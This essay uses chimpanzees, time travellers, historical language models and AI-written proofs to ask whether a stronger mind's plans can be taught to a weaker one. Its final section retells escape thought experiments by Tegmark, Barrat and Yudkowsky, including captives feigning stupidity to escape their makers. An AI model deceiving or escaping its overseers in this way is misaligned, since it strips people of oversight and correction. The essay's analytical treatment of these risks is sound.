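Chimpanzees have recently done better on tests of reasoning than many researchers expected. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) hid food in one of two boxes at Ngamba Island and gave chimpanzees a strong clue (seeing a piece of apple) and a weak one (hearing something rattle). The chimpanzees tended to switch boxes when a weak clue was followed by a strong clue for the other box, but tended to keep their choice when the strong clue came first. Each of the five experiments included between 15 and 23 chimpanzees, according to ThePrint's *AI thinks it's smart. Chimps may beg to differ*.

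Two of the experiments tested more than the choice between strong and weak clues. In one, ScienceAlert reports, the chimpanzees gave more weight to the sound of a second piece of food dropping into a box than to a repeat of the first rattle, which added no new information. In the other, the researchers undermined a clue after the chimpanzee had relied on it. The programme of a European philosophy and psychology conference, ESPP (2026), describes the version that used sound. A chimpanzee chose the box that rattled, and the experimenter then took out either a stone, which would explain the rattle, or a leaf, which would not. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often after seeing the stone.

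Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees can reflect on their evidence, an ability that philosophers have often attributed only to humans. This is hard to reconcile with Povinelli's earlier proposal, in *Of apes & men* (2004), that chimpanzees form concepts only of things they can observe, not hidden ones such as forces or beliefs. His chimpanzees begged for food from a person with a blindfold over the eyes as readily as from one with a blindfold over the mouth, a mistake that two-year-old children did not make. Leavens and colleagues cite later studies in which chimpanzees did respond to whether a person could see them.

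Chimpanzees are still far from reliable at such reasoning. In *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick is intact or broken*, only one of 12 apes passed the first version of the test. Sceptics also explain some apparent reflection in animals as a simple response to feeling uncertain, though that doesn't easily explain the stone and the leaf. The belief experiments give some reason to read the top row of the table less pessimistically, because a chimpanzee who can discard bad evidence already has part of what science requires, even though it lacks a stock of good evidence that others have collected and written down.

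### Chimpanzees in human homes

Researchers have several times reversed the roles in these thought experiments by raising an ape among people. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months with their ten-month-old son, Donald. They dressed, fed and talked to the two alike. At first Gua was better at obeying spoken requests, but by the end Donald was slightly ahead. Donald learned to bark for food as Gua did, but Gua never learned to say a word.

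In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki and spent years trying to teach her to talk. She learned to say about four words, including "mama" and "cup", in a hoarse whisper. Since chimpanzees have little control over their voices, later researchers used hand signs and printed symbols instead.

The bonobo Kanzi learned symbols by watching researchers teach his adoptive mother. His keyboard eventually had about 450 symbols, and he used perhaps 30 or 40 on an ordinary day. *Animals as Communication Partners* reports that he put the soap in the refrigerator when asked. He responded differently to "put the tomato in the oil" and "put some oil in the tomato". But when asked for the tomato and the oil, he usually brought only one. His grammar stopped developing at about the level where three-year-old children start to improve rapidly.

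The psychologist Sarah Boysen offered chimpanzees two amounts of food and gave them whichever amount they did not choose. They would have got more by choosing the smaller amount, but they kept reaching for the larger. When Boysen replaced the food with numerals, chimpanzees who had learned them, including one called Sheba, could pick the smaller number. Numerals, a human invention, had given them more self-control.

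According to *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* (Kalan and Tennie, 2026), apes raised among people tend to learn better from others, and early contact with people makes orangutans more curious. Training chimpanzees to imitate also altered the structure of their brains. *Naïve, unenculturated chimpanzees fail to make and use flaked stone tools* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees raised in a human environment were better than other chimpanzees at choosing a rake that would work. Researchers disagree about whether such experiences give apes new kinds of thinking or mainly teach them that people are worth watching.

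The evidence comes from a handful of apes, and some of it is anecdotes from researchers who were very attached to them. Living with people isn't always good for apes, and Kalan and Tennie warn against treating the performance of traumatised or deprived captives as the limit of what apes can do. Even so, human culture made a visible difference to these apes, though all of them learned far less than an ordinary child does before starting school.

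### Tomasello and Heyes

The studies of apes in human homes are relevant to the dispute about the fifty infants. Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, thinks that humans evolved to imitate, while Heyes thinks that babies learn to imitate from adults. For example, when an adult copies a baby's smile, the baby may link the sight of a smile with the feeling of making one.

In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns stick out their tongues when an adult does, which seemed to show that imitation is inborn. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues found that newborns are just as likely to do so when the adult does something else. This removes a reason to think that babies are born imitating, but it doesn't show that Heyes is right, because evolved abilities can appear after birth. Walking on two legs evolved, for example, but children don't walk until they are about a year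 old.

Experiments with apes partly support each side. Chimpanzees become better at copying people after training, which suggests that experience can produce some of what Tomasello attributes to evolution. Yet Kanzi heard a lot of English and still had trouble with sentences that young children understand, so some relevant difference between the species is probably biological. That difference could be general, such as how much they can hold in mind at once.

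A better test would compare children whose caregivers often copy them with children whose caregivers rarely do. If Heyes is right, the children who are rarely copied should imitate less well but catch up with practice. If Tomasello is right, imitation should develop at about the same ages in both groups. But every human society surrounds babies with culture from birth, so natural differences in how much caregivers copy children may be too small to settle the question.

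### Henrich's forest and the stranded explorers

In *How did humans spread to all ecosystems?*, Joseph Henrich (2016) asks readers to imagine a survival contest in which human adults keep their education but lose their equipment. The readers and their colleagues parachute into a remote African forest along with a troop of capuchin monkeys, and neither team has even a knife or a pair of shoes. The team with more survivors after a year wins. Henrich expects the humans to lose "probably pretty badly", because few office workers can light a fire without matches or tell which plants are poisonous.

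Capuchins come from Central and South America, so the forest would be unfamiliar to them too. But they can eat much of what they find raw, and they already know how to live in trees. The office workers' knowledge would be of little use there. Henrich's prediction is plausible, though nobody has tested it. A longer contest might favour the humans, because they could tell one another which berries had made them ill.

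Explorers have come close to carrying out the human half of this thought experiment. Sir John Franklin set off for the Arctic in 1845 with two well-equipped ships. Ice trapped them, and Franklin and all 128 of his men died in an area where Inuit families had lived for generations. According to *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the Inuit name for a nearby bay means "lots of fat". The Inuit knew how to hunt seals, build snow houses and heat them with seal oil, but Franklin's men did not work these things out in three years.

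In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia. The local Yandruwandha people made flour from a fern called nardoo, using a method that made it safe to eat. Burke and Wills ate large amounts of nardoo without preparing it properly, and both died. Their companion John King survived by living with the Yandruwandha until a rescue party arrived.

Henrich also cites stranded explorers in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, and their cases support his argument. But disasters make better stories than successes, and the explorers had other problems. Franklin's crew was probably too large to live off local hunting, even with Inuit skills. Some castaways have also done well. Five men from the schooner *Grafton*, wrecked on the Auckland Islands in 1864, built a hut and a forge, and after about a year and a half three of them sailed a rebuilt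 dinghy to New Zealand for help. They had tools and scrap iron from the wreck, and one of them knew enough about metalworking to make nails.

King's survival matters as much as the deaths of Burke and Wills. He lived because other people knew what to eat and he could live as they did. A chimpanzee in his place could have accepted cooked nardoo but could not have asked how to make it or told the rescuers about it afterwards.

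### Brain size and neuron counts

An adult human brain weighs about 1.35 kilograms, and a chimpanzee brain a little under 400 grams. The usual estimates are 86 billion neurons for a human and about 28 billion for a chimpanzee. In the cerebral cortex, which is heavily involved in planning and reasoning, humans have about 16 billion and chimpanzees between 6 and 7.5 billion. Each human figure is two to four times the chimpanzee figure, a much smaller difference than the one between the sticks chimpanzees use to catch termites and the space stations humans build.

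Brain size alone doesn't predict what a species can do. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. A long-finned pilot whale seems to have more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a human. The brain's organisation also matters. Povinelli describes an arrangement of cells in the human visual cortex that the neuroscientist Todd Preuss did not find in chimpanzees.

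Culture may explain part of the difference in brain size. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last two million years, and Henrich argues that the need to store and organise cultural knowledge drove this growth. If he is right, early culture helped produce the modern human brain, so the rows and columns of the table are not independent.

### Filling in the table

The evidence supports a description for three of the four cells, though not a number for any of them.

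| What the evidence supports | Without cumulative culture | With human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee brain | Well known: simple tools, gestures and local traditions, perhaps with a little accumulation | Known from a few apes: symbols, some arithmetic and a toddler's understanding of speech |
| Human brain | Unknown | Well known: language, science and industry |

Chimpanzees have some culture even in the wild, so the top left-hand cell doesn't really describe a chimpanzee without culture. The most useful comparison is in the right-hand column, because Gua and Donald had nearly the same upbringing. When both species grow up with people, the difference between them is small at first but very large by adulthood.

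No study has measured untaught humans. The toddlers in Herrmann's study had lived among people for two and a half years, Burke and Wills had done so for decades, and most isolated children had been neglected or abused. The score of 5 could therefore be far too low, or it could be too high if the only measure were survival in a forest.

The earlier calculation doesn't depend much on the untaught human's score. If that score were 50, changing the brain first would account for 49 of the 999 points, or about 5% of the gap instead of 0.4%. Changing it after adding culture would still account for 997. That second figure depends more on the score of a chimpanzee with human culture, but even if that score rose from 3 to 30, the brain would still account for 970 points, or 97%. A chimpanzee raised among people would have to score more than 500 to bring that share below half, and nothing Kanzi or Sheba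 did suggests a score close to that.

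## An able adult who lacks recent knowledge

A time traveller from an earlier century is easier to think about than an untaught child, because nobody knows what a human brain could do if it had been taught almost nothing. The time traveller is an adult who grew up among people, speaks a language and has a trade, so their mind developed normally and they lack only what people have found out since.

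### An air conditioner in 1517

In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky imagined showing somebody from 1517 the design of an air conditioner. He expected that they would understand the problem of cooling a house well enough, but would not recognise the design as a good solution until they saw the result. *strong uncontainability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, sets the example in the tenth century and lists some solutions someone from that time might offer, such as moving somewhere cooler or leading a stream through the living room.

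An air conditioner pumps a fluid round a closed loop of pipe that runs partly indoors and partly outdoors. Some machines use propane. On a day when the room is at 27 °C and the street is at 35 °C, one trip round the loop goes roughly like this:

1. Liquid propane enters a coil of pipe indoors at about six times atmospheric pressure. At that pressure it boils at 10 °C. The air in the room is warmer than that, so heat flows from the air into the propane and boils it. The air leaves the coil cooler.
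2. A compressor squeezes the vapour to about fifteen times atmospheric pressure. Squeezing a gas heats it, in this case to more than 50 °C.
3. The hot vapour flows through a second coil outdoors. It is now hotter than the street, so it loses heat to the outside air. At this pressure propane condenses at about 45 °C, and as it turns back into liquid it gives up the heat it collected indoors.
4. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into the low-pressure part of the loop. Some of it boils immediately and takes heat from the rest, which brings the propane back down to 10 °C.

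For each unit of electrical energy, a typical machine moves about three units of heat out of the house.

Somebody from 1517 would know part of this. They have felt wet clothes chill the skin, and they may keep water cool in a porous clay jar. But they also know that heat goes from hot things to cold things, so a drawing of heat going from a cool room to a hotter street would look as wrong to them as water running uphill. They don't know how pressure and temperature are related. Compressing a gas warms it, and a liquid boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure. Without knowing this, they would see no purpose in the compressor, which would look to them like a pump. They also wouldn't know that electricity could drive it.

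### Plans nobody foresaw and plans nobody would recognise

Yudkowsky calls this situation *strong cognitive uncontainability*. An agent is strongly uncontainable, relative to us, if it can use facts we lack to make plans that we would not expect to work even if we saw them in full. The LessWrong article adds the condition that we would not expect the plan to work "without being told further background facts".

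In a weaker and much more common case, we fail to think of a plan but would immediately understand it if we were shown it. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of cooling a house by running cool river water over surfaces inside it. A medieval householder who had never thought of this would see at once why it would work. A novice's game against a strong chess program is similar. The novice cannot predict all the program's moves, since anyone who could would be able to play at least as well by making them, but the novice knows the rules and can see afterwards that the king is trapped.

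Yudkowsky points out that a program's plans may surprise people because it searches among options they rarely consider, even if the program is worse than they are overall. Being surprised by an AI is therefore poor evidence that it knows something we don't.

The strong version also depends on the subject. Nobody is strongly uncontainable at noughts and crosses, because an adult can learn to play it perfectly. The LessWrong article gives arguments on both sides, one of which is that human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, so a more capable mind might well find ways of influencing people that we would expect to fail. Chemistry seems safer, because we know its rules precisely enough to be confident that no mind, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

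People in the tenth century could not know which of their beliefs about the world were incomplete. The same may be true of us, which is a general reason for doubt, although we have tested our physics far more rigorously than they did theirs.

### The teaching test

Yudkowsky describes the gap between a human and a chimpanzee as "similar but much larger". It is larger, but also seems to differ in kind, because somebody can tell the person from 1517 the missing facts.

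The lesson might take an afternoon. A hand pump grows warm as the pupil works it. Spirits, which people already distilled in 1517, feel cold as they dry on the wrist. With a better pump, a teacher could make lukewarm water boil by drawing the air out of its glass vessel. The teacher could then show the pupil two drawings of the air conditioner, one with the fluid running the wrong way, so that the machine would heat the house. A pupil who picks the right drawing and can explain why understands the law.

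No teacher could get a chimpanzee to that point. This suggests a general test for any plan that one mind has and another cannot recognise. A tester gives the second mind the best possible teaching and as much time as it can use, then asks it to tell the plan from a similar one that would fail. If it succeeds, it lacked only knowledge, but if it still fails, it probably lacks the capacity. The test requires a choice between two plans because a pupil can repeat an explanation without understanding it.

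| | On seeing the design | After lessons | After using the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person from 1517, river water | Expects it to work | Needs none | Knows that it works |
| Person from 1517, air conditioner | Doubts it | Understands why it works | Knows that it works |
| Chimpanzee, air conditioner | Sees marks on paper | Sees marks on paper | May learn that the box blows cold air |

The right-hand column shows why being able to use a machine is a bad measure of understanding. The chimpanzees in Zambia learned to work a peanut dispenser by watching a trained companion, and a chimpanzee could surely learn to press the button on an air conditioner.

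Passing the test gives people little protection when they must decide quickly. Someone from 1517 who has one evening to decide whether to let a stranger install the machine in the bedroom is hardly better able to judge than a chimpanzee. They could learn the law, but only from a teacher who has the time and is willing to teach it honestly.

### Explanations that are too long

The air conditioner is an easy case because the missing law is short. A bright eighteen-year-old would need most of a decade of study to follow the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That still counts as passing, since the student eventually understands the proof. But if an explanation took two hundred years of study, a person might be able to understand every step but would die before finishing.

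People already deal with a milder form of this problem by dividing the work. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, and it fills more than ten thousand journal pages. Very few people have ever understood all of it. Together, the mathematicians pass the teaching test even where most of them would fail it alone, provided they can rely on one another's reports.

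Some proofs are too large even for that. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all share a colour. One can do this for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The full proof took up 200 terabytes. A clerk could check any line of it, and with unlimited time could check them all, but might still have no idea why the colouring first fails at 7,825. The LessWrong article sets aside as trivial the similar case of a person who carries out another mind's thinking by following rules on paper. That seems right, because such a person could not say what would happen if the problem changed slightly.

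A contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines waking for one day every month while everyone else carries on as normal, and expects to be completely overwhelmed after a few of those days. Each new development might be easy to explain, but the sleeper has only one day to learn about each month of news, and so falls further behind every month. A gap in knowledge can therefore be permanent even between people of equal capacity.

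Most people today also take air conditioners on trust. They know roughly as much about the temperature-pressure relation as the person from 1517, but they can rely on engineers who understand it and could explain it to them. If nobody understood the machine, its owners could judge it only by its past performance, as a chimpanzee would have to.

### A modern adult sent back to 1517

The engineer in the forest could not make bronze, and she had nobody to ask. If she landed in a European town in 1517 instead, she could watch people cast bronze bells and cannon, or become their apprentice.

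She knows the law that makes an air conditioner possible and can draw the whole loop from memory. But she has no propane, no electric motor and no idea how to make a pipe that will hold fifteen atmospheres without leaking. Jacob Perkins did not patent a refrigerating machine that worked on this principle until 1834. People would have little reason to believe her theory about heat without a demonstration, so her best hope might be to persuade a bell-founder to help her build an air pump, as Otto von Guericke did around 1650, and use it to boil lukewarm water in front of an audience.

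Both she and the founder pass the teaching test, since each can learn what the other knows. Her case also shows that the knowledge separating 1517 from today is spread across a whole population. Yudkowsky says the 21st century is strongly uncontainable from the standpoint of the 11th. That is true of the century, but hardly of one person from it who arrives without books or tools. In this respect, an AI that has read much of what people have written is more like the century than like the engineer.

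When an AI is built also matters. Another contributor to the same discussion doubts that a language model could have done much in 1950, even with today's computers and code, because there was no internet for it to learn from.

### What schooling does to test scores

Scores on intelligence tests have risen over the generations, which is not what one might expect if people of different eras differ mainly in knowledge, since the tests are supposed to measure something more basic than facts. The rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who made it famous in the 1980s. Dutch men tested at eighteen in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher than those tested in 1952 on the same test of abstract patterns. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of about 2.8 points per decade between 1909 and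 2013. The rise was fastest on tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material, which depend least on vocabulary and general knowledge.

At that rate, an average person in 1909 would score about 71 by 2013 standards, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Few people believe that half of our great-grandparents had an intellectual disability. Extending the trend back to 1517 gives an average score of minus 39, so the trend must have started later, and the scores cannot simply measure capacity.

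Schooling explains part of the rise. Norway lengthened compulsory education from seven years to nine at different times in different districts, so Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway could estimate the effect on young men who would otherwise have left school early. Each extra year raised their scores at about age nineteen by 3.7 points. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined this kind of evidence from more than 600,000 people and estimated a gain of one to five points per year of schooling. Better nutrition, better health and smaller families may account for some of the rest. The rise has stopped or reversed in several countries. Norwegian scores began to fall among men born after the mid-1970s, even between brothers, which points to a change in surroundings rather than in genes.

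School teaches people, among other things, to answer a question from the information it gives. In the early 1930s the psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Uzbekistan that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there were. Many who had never been to school declined to answer about a place they hadn't seen. Villagers with a year or two of schooling usually said that the bears were white.

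The time traveller therefore lacks habits of thought as well as facts, and an afternoon may be too short for the lesson. The traveller might first have to get used to reasoning from a diagram of an invisible process. But a year or two of school made a large difference to Luria's villagers, while Kanzi's grammar never got beyond a small child's despite years of training.

### Language models from the past

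Researchers can now build something like the person from 1517 by training a language model only on text from before a chosen date. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes a thought experiment in which the writer Adam Mastroianni predicted the result. He imagined a super-smart AI in ancient Greece that had read everything. If asked how to land on the moon, it would answer that the moon "is a god floating in the sky". The example is a little unfair to the Greeks, because Anaxagoras taught in the fifth century BC that the moon was made of earth. The AI would have read that view too, but it still would not have learned how to build a rocket.

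Several such models exist. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes one that learned from 136,302 documents, mostly British, from 1800 to 1875, just before the telephone was invented. The model's prose is often incoherent. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a larger one and used only words from the historical documents when training it to converse, so that modern ideas could not enter at that stage.

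*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) offers the most informative comparison. The researchers trained one model, talkie, on English text published before 1931, and a "modern twin" on text from the web, using the same design and amount of computation. The pair is close to the time-traveller case because the models have roughly the same capacity but different knowledge. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut its lead by about half. The two performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the lead is partly due to bad scans of old books. A model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions gets only 30% of the benefit it would get from human ones.

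They also gave their historical models a small version of the teaching test. Nobody in 1930 had seen a programming language, so they showed the models a few short Python programs and asked for new ones. Given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, talkie wrote the function that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to the examples. Performance improved slowly with model size. A mathematically gifted person from 1930 would surely get much further with a month to learn, but the models had only a handful of examples.

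It is difficult to keep recent information out of a training set of old texts. Even one modern introduction to an old book, or one wrong date in a library catalogue, can add some. Talkie, for example, has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War.

### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed using such a model to test for human-level AI. El País' *El test de Einstein* (2026) reports that the model would learn everything people knew up to 1911 and then be tested on whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis thought current systems "clearly would not be capable of doing that", according to Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO*.

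The cutoff date is meant to stop the AI from remembering the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much recognition can matter. A fairly small language model had to say which of two scientific proposals reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87% of the time when the proposals had their real names and 48% when the names were meaningless; guessing would score 50%. Even with meaningless names, it got relativity right every time, apparently because it recognised the formula. But replacing the names also lowered its score on two invented episodes, so descriptive names seem to help even when there is no history to remember. Researchers can also prevent recall by testing a model on the physics of an invented world, as in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026).

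Early attempts at Hassabis's test have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers included the suggestion that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea. The model did not develop the idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without the reasoning.

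Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects language models to keep failing. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he accepts that a model could probably work out general relativity if given Einstein's starting assumptions, but argues that it could not have come up with them, because there was too little data to suggest them. In his example, explained in The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Newton's theory fitted almost everything except a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an unseen planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had no reason to rethink space and time over such a small error. Einstein started instead from the thought that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight.

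If Zahavy is right about where the difficulty lies, 1911 is an odd cutoff. Einstein published his idea about acceleration and gravity in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. A model trained on everything written up to the end of 1911 would already have the assumption that Zahavy thinks it could never invent. The model would still have to find the mathematics of curved space and recognize that it applied to gravity, which took Einstein four more years. A cutoff of 1906 would test Zahavy's claim better.

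The failures so far are weak evidence of what the best AI could do, because all these models are tiny by current standards. Levine and colleagues planned to build one at the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, next. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1911 to train anything like a frontier model, so a fair version of the test may be impossible.

### Can people follow an AI's proofs?

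With the most capable AI systems, people are increasingly the ones who need teaching. Mathematics is the best place to see this, because an AI's mathematical result comes with a complete argument that a person can try to follow.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that went back to a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that prominent mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper about it. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan told Nature, in an interview that 张 summarises, that the AI had introduced some small new abstractions while combining ideas already in the literature. The proof is like the river water, or at most like an air conditioner with a short manual, because specialists could follow it once they had it, even though nobody had found it in eighty years.

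OpenAI's October 2026 proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions was a harder case. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A computer had checked the proof, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it within weeks. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof depends on. They evidently understood enough of the proof to see where its ideas came from.

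Computer checking lets people accept a proof without understanding it. In the proof language Lean, a small program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People then have to check only that the formal statement means what they think it means. Henry Yuen described a specialist's experience of this in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. The problem concerns two separated players who share entangled particles and cannot be sure of winning some game. Their chance of winning many copies of the game at once should shrink as the number of copies grows. In 2016 Yuen proved that it shrinks at least polynomially, for example to a quarter when the number of copies doubles. He had always meant to show that it shrinks exponentially, so that every additional copy cuts it by at least some fixed proportion. OpenAI's proof of this arrived in a busy week, and he wrote that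 he presumed it was correct, since there was supposedly a version in Lean. Yuen could almost certainly learn the argument, but he relied on the reported check because he hadn't yet had time to read the proof.

Lack of time may become the main problem. The committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, warns in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. The video tests whether the author can teach the work, but it is a rather weak test because a person can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Questions from another expert, such as what would go wrong if one assumption were dropped, would be harder to prepare for.

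Physics may produce cases that fail the test. At Yale University, Logan Wright's group lets Anthropic's Claude choose which laser pulses strike a rubidium atom and then collect the results, and it can do in one night what would take a person a week. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, Wright expects that an AI will soon design an experiment that people cannot comprehend, and it is an open question whether such results would count as science. Physicists who did not understand the design at first sight would be in the position of the person from 1517. They would be in the chimpanzee's position only if they asked the AI to explain it, studied for years, and still could not tell the design from one that would not work.

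## A capable mind held by less capable ones

The third role reversal is the first in which the less capable side tries to keep the more capable mind under control. It has locked the captive in and decides what the captive may do.

### Children, mice and a playground

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark asks the reader to imagine that a disease has killed everyone else over the age of five. A group of kindergartners has locked the reader in a cell and "tasked you with the goal of helping humanity flourish" (quoted in the study guide SuperSummary). Tegmark expects the reader to find explaining things to them "frustratingly inefficient". The children can't read, so written instructions are useless until the reader has taught them. They are afraid to let the reader out, and they will turn down any suggestion that looks risky, even a good one, because they can't tell which suggestions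 are good. Tegmark bets that the reader will try to get out even if the reader and the children want exactly the same thing, because the reader could do the job better from outside.

In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the documentary maker James Barrat asks readers to imagine being held prisoner by mice they can talk to. He asks how readers would try to escape and how they would feel about the mice afterwards, even if they learned that the mice had created them. He doubts that readers would feel grateful. A class exercise at Roanoke College asks about feelings and escape separately, which makes sense because a person can be fond of their captors and still want to be free.

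The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, uses three-year-olds instead of chimpanzees. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* quotes him asking an audience to imagine being "in charge of a playground of 3-year-olds, and you worked for them". The quote has the listener both supervising the children and working for them, but another remark at the same conference in August 2025 clarifies his meaning. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports him warning that AI might control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy.

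By October 2026 Hinton was also comparing people with rats. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports his warning that machines may come to understand things our brains cannot, just as rats will never understand prime numbers. A rat would fail the teaching test however long the lessons lasted, but most three-year-olds would eventually pass it, because they will understand prime numbers by the age of twelve.

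### A message from slow makers

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky casts all of humanity as the AI, although the reader doesn't learn this until near the end. The people in the story have an average IQ of 140 on our scale, and one in a thousand could be an Einstein.

One night the stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. Astronomers record the changes as a string of *bits*, each of which can take only two values. The string stops after seven weeks, at 4,194,304 bits. That is half a megabyte, less than a typical phone photograph. The bits turn out to form a grid.

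Scientists work on the grid for ten years, and two theories survive. One is that it is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is a pattern that develops step by step under fixed rules. Then the stars start flickering again with a second grid. Within 128 bits, or about two minutes, it is clear that the new grid fits the first theory and looks nothing like what the second predicts.

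More grids follow, which are frames of a video. After thousands of years, people can make out creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word for "rock". The creatures live outside our universe, which is a simulation running on one of their computers, and they are slow and not very bright. The creatures take another million years to explain how to reply. Humans pretend to be stupid, learn how the creatures think, and eventually escape their control.

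For the creatures, this takes three days from when they began speaking to us. For humans, it takes half a billion years. The ratio is

500,000,000 × 365.25 ÷ 3 ≈ 61 billion to one.

One second for the makers is therefore about 1,900 years for the humans, so a maker who looks away for five seconds misses more than 9,000 years.

The humans don't do an enormous amount of thinking in total. For most of the story, nearly everyone is frozen, and nine people at a time look after the Earth. Over half a billion years, that adds up to 4.5 billion years of human experience, which everyone alive today together lives through in less than seven months. The makers are at a disadvantage mainly because they have so little time to notice anything. If the humans were only a hundred times as fast as the makers, three days for the makers would be about ten months for the humans.

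### How much thirty bits can settle

Yudkowsky draws a lesson more about evidence than speed. He thinks even Einstein fell far short of using his data efficiently, and that people greatly underestimate how much a better reasoner could learn from very little data.

Suppose exactly one of N hypotheses is true and all are equally likely. The most useful yes-or-no observation is one that half of them predict and half don't, because either answer eliminates half. After k such observations, N/2ᵏ hypotheses remain. Only one remains when 2ᵏ reaches N, so finding it takes about log₂ N bits. A billion hypotheses require 30 bits, since 2²⁹ is about 537 million and 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. Picking out one person from everyone on Earth takes only 33 bits.

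A single bit can eliminate more than half the hypotheses if the answer is a surprise. Someone who asks "Is it number 17?" may hear yes and finish at once. But the answer will almost certainly be no, which eliminates only one hypothesis in a billion, so the question is very bad on average.

In the comments on the story, a reader asked how much more data a weaker reasoner needs. Suppose a good reasoner eliminates half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation and a weaker one eliminates a quarter. To narrow a billion hypotheses to one, the good reasoner needs about 30 observations and the weaker one about 73, or 2.4 times as many. This ratio stays almost the same for any large number of hypotheses. A reasoner who eliminates only 1% each time needs more than 2,000 observations.

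These figures measure how much evidence is needed, not how much computation it takes to use it. A modern encryption key may be 128 bits long, and someone who has a short message in both plain and encrypted form usually has enough evidence to identify the key. But there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a computer that tried a trillion trillion of them every second would need about eleven million years to try them all. Yudkowsky's theoretical limit assumes a reasoner with infinite computing power that compares every hypothesis a computer could express and favours the simpler ones. He says nothing in the story comes close to this limit. Real machines can't either, so we can't use it to estimate how far above Einstein an actual AI would be.

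The arithmetic also works only if the right hypothesis is already on the list. Yudkowsky answers that mathematicians invent far more mathematics than anyone has yet needed. Riemann, for example, worked out the geometry of curved space decades before Einstein used it.

### Questions that need an experiment

Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. At thirty frames a second, the apple has fallen about two centimetres by then. Over that distance, the two theories' predictions differ by less than one part in a billion, which is much less than the width of an atom. No webcam can detect that difference, so the video could not show that general relativity was true, even if a brilliant viewer thought of it.

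The story illustrates the difficulty. A planet of geniuses could not choose between two theories for ten years, until two minutes of new data settled the question.

The proton's lifetime is a real example. Physicists have watched huge tanks of water for decades without seeing a proton decay, so if protons decay at all, their average lifetime must be extremely long. Lifetimes of 10³⁶ and 10³⁸ years would both fit these observations. Better reasoning might favour a theory that predicts one or the other, but checking it would need a much larger tank or much longer observation. Yudkowsky grants the general point when he writes that a bit carries no information about a quantity it is unrelated to.

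Thinking faster does little to shorten the wait for experimental results. If developing a drug takes ten years and six of them go on trials, a scientist who thinks a million times faster will finish in six years and two minutes. For the humans in the story, an experiment that takes the makers one day lasts 167 million years. They get around this partly by reading the makers' physics papers, from which they learn more than the makers did, but the experiments in those papers still had to be carried out at the makers' pace.

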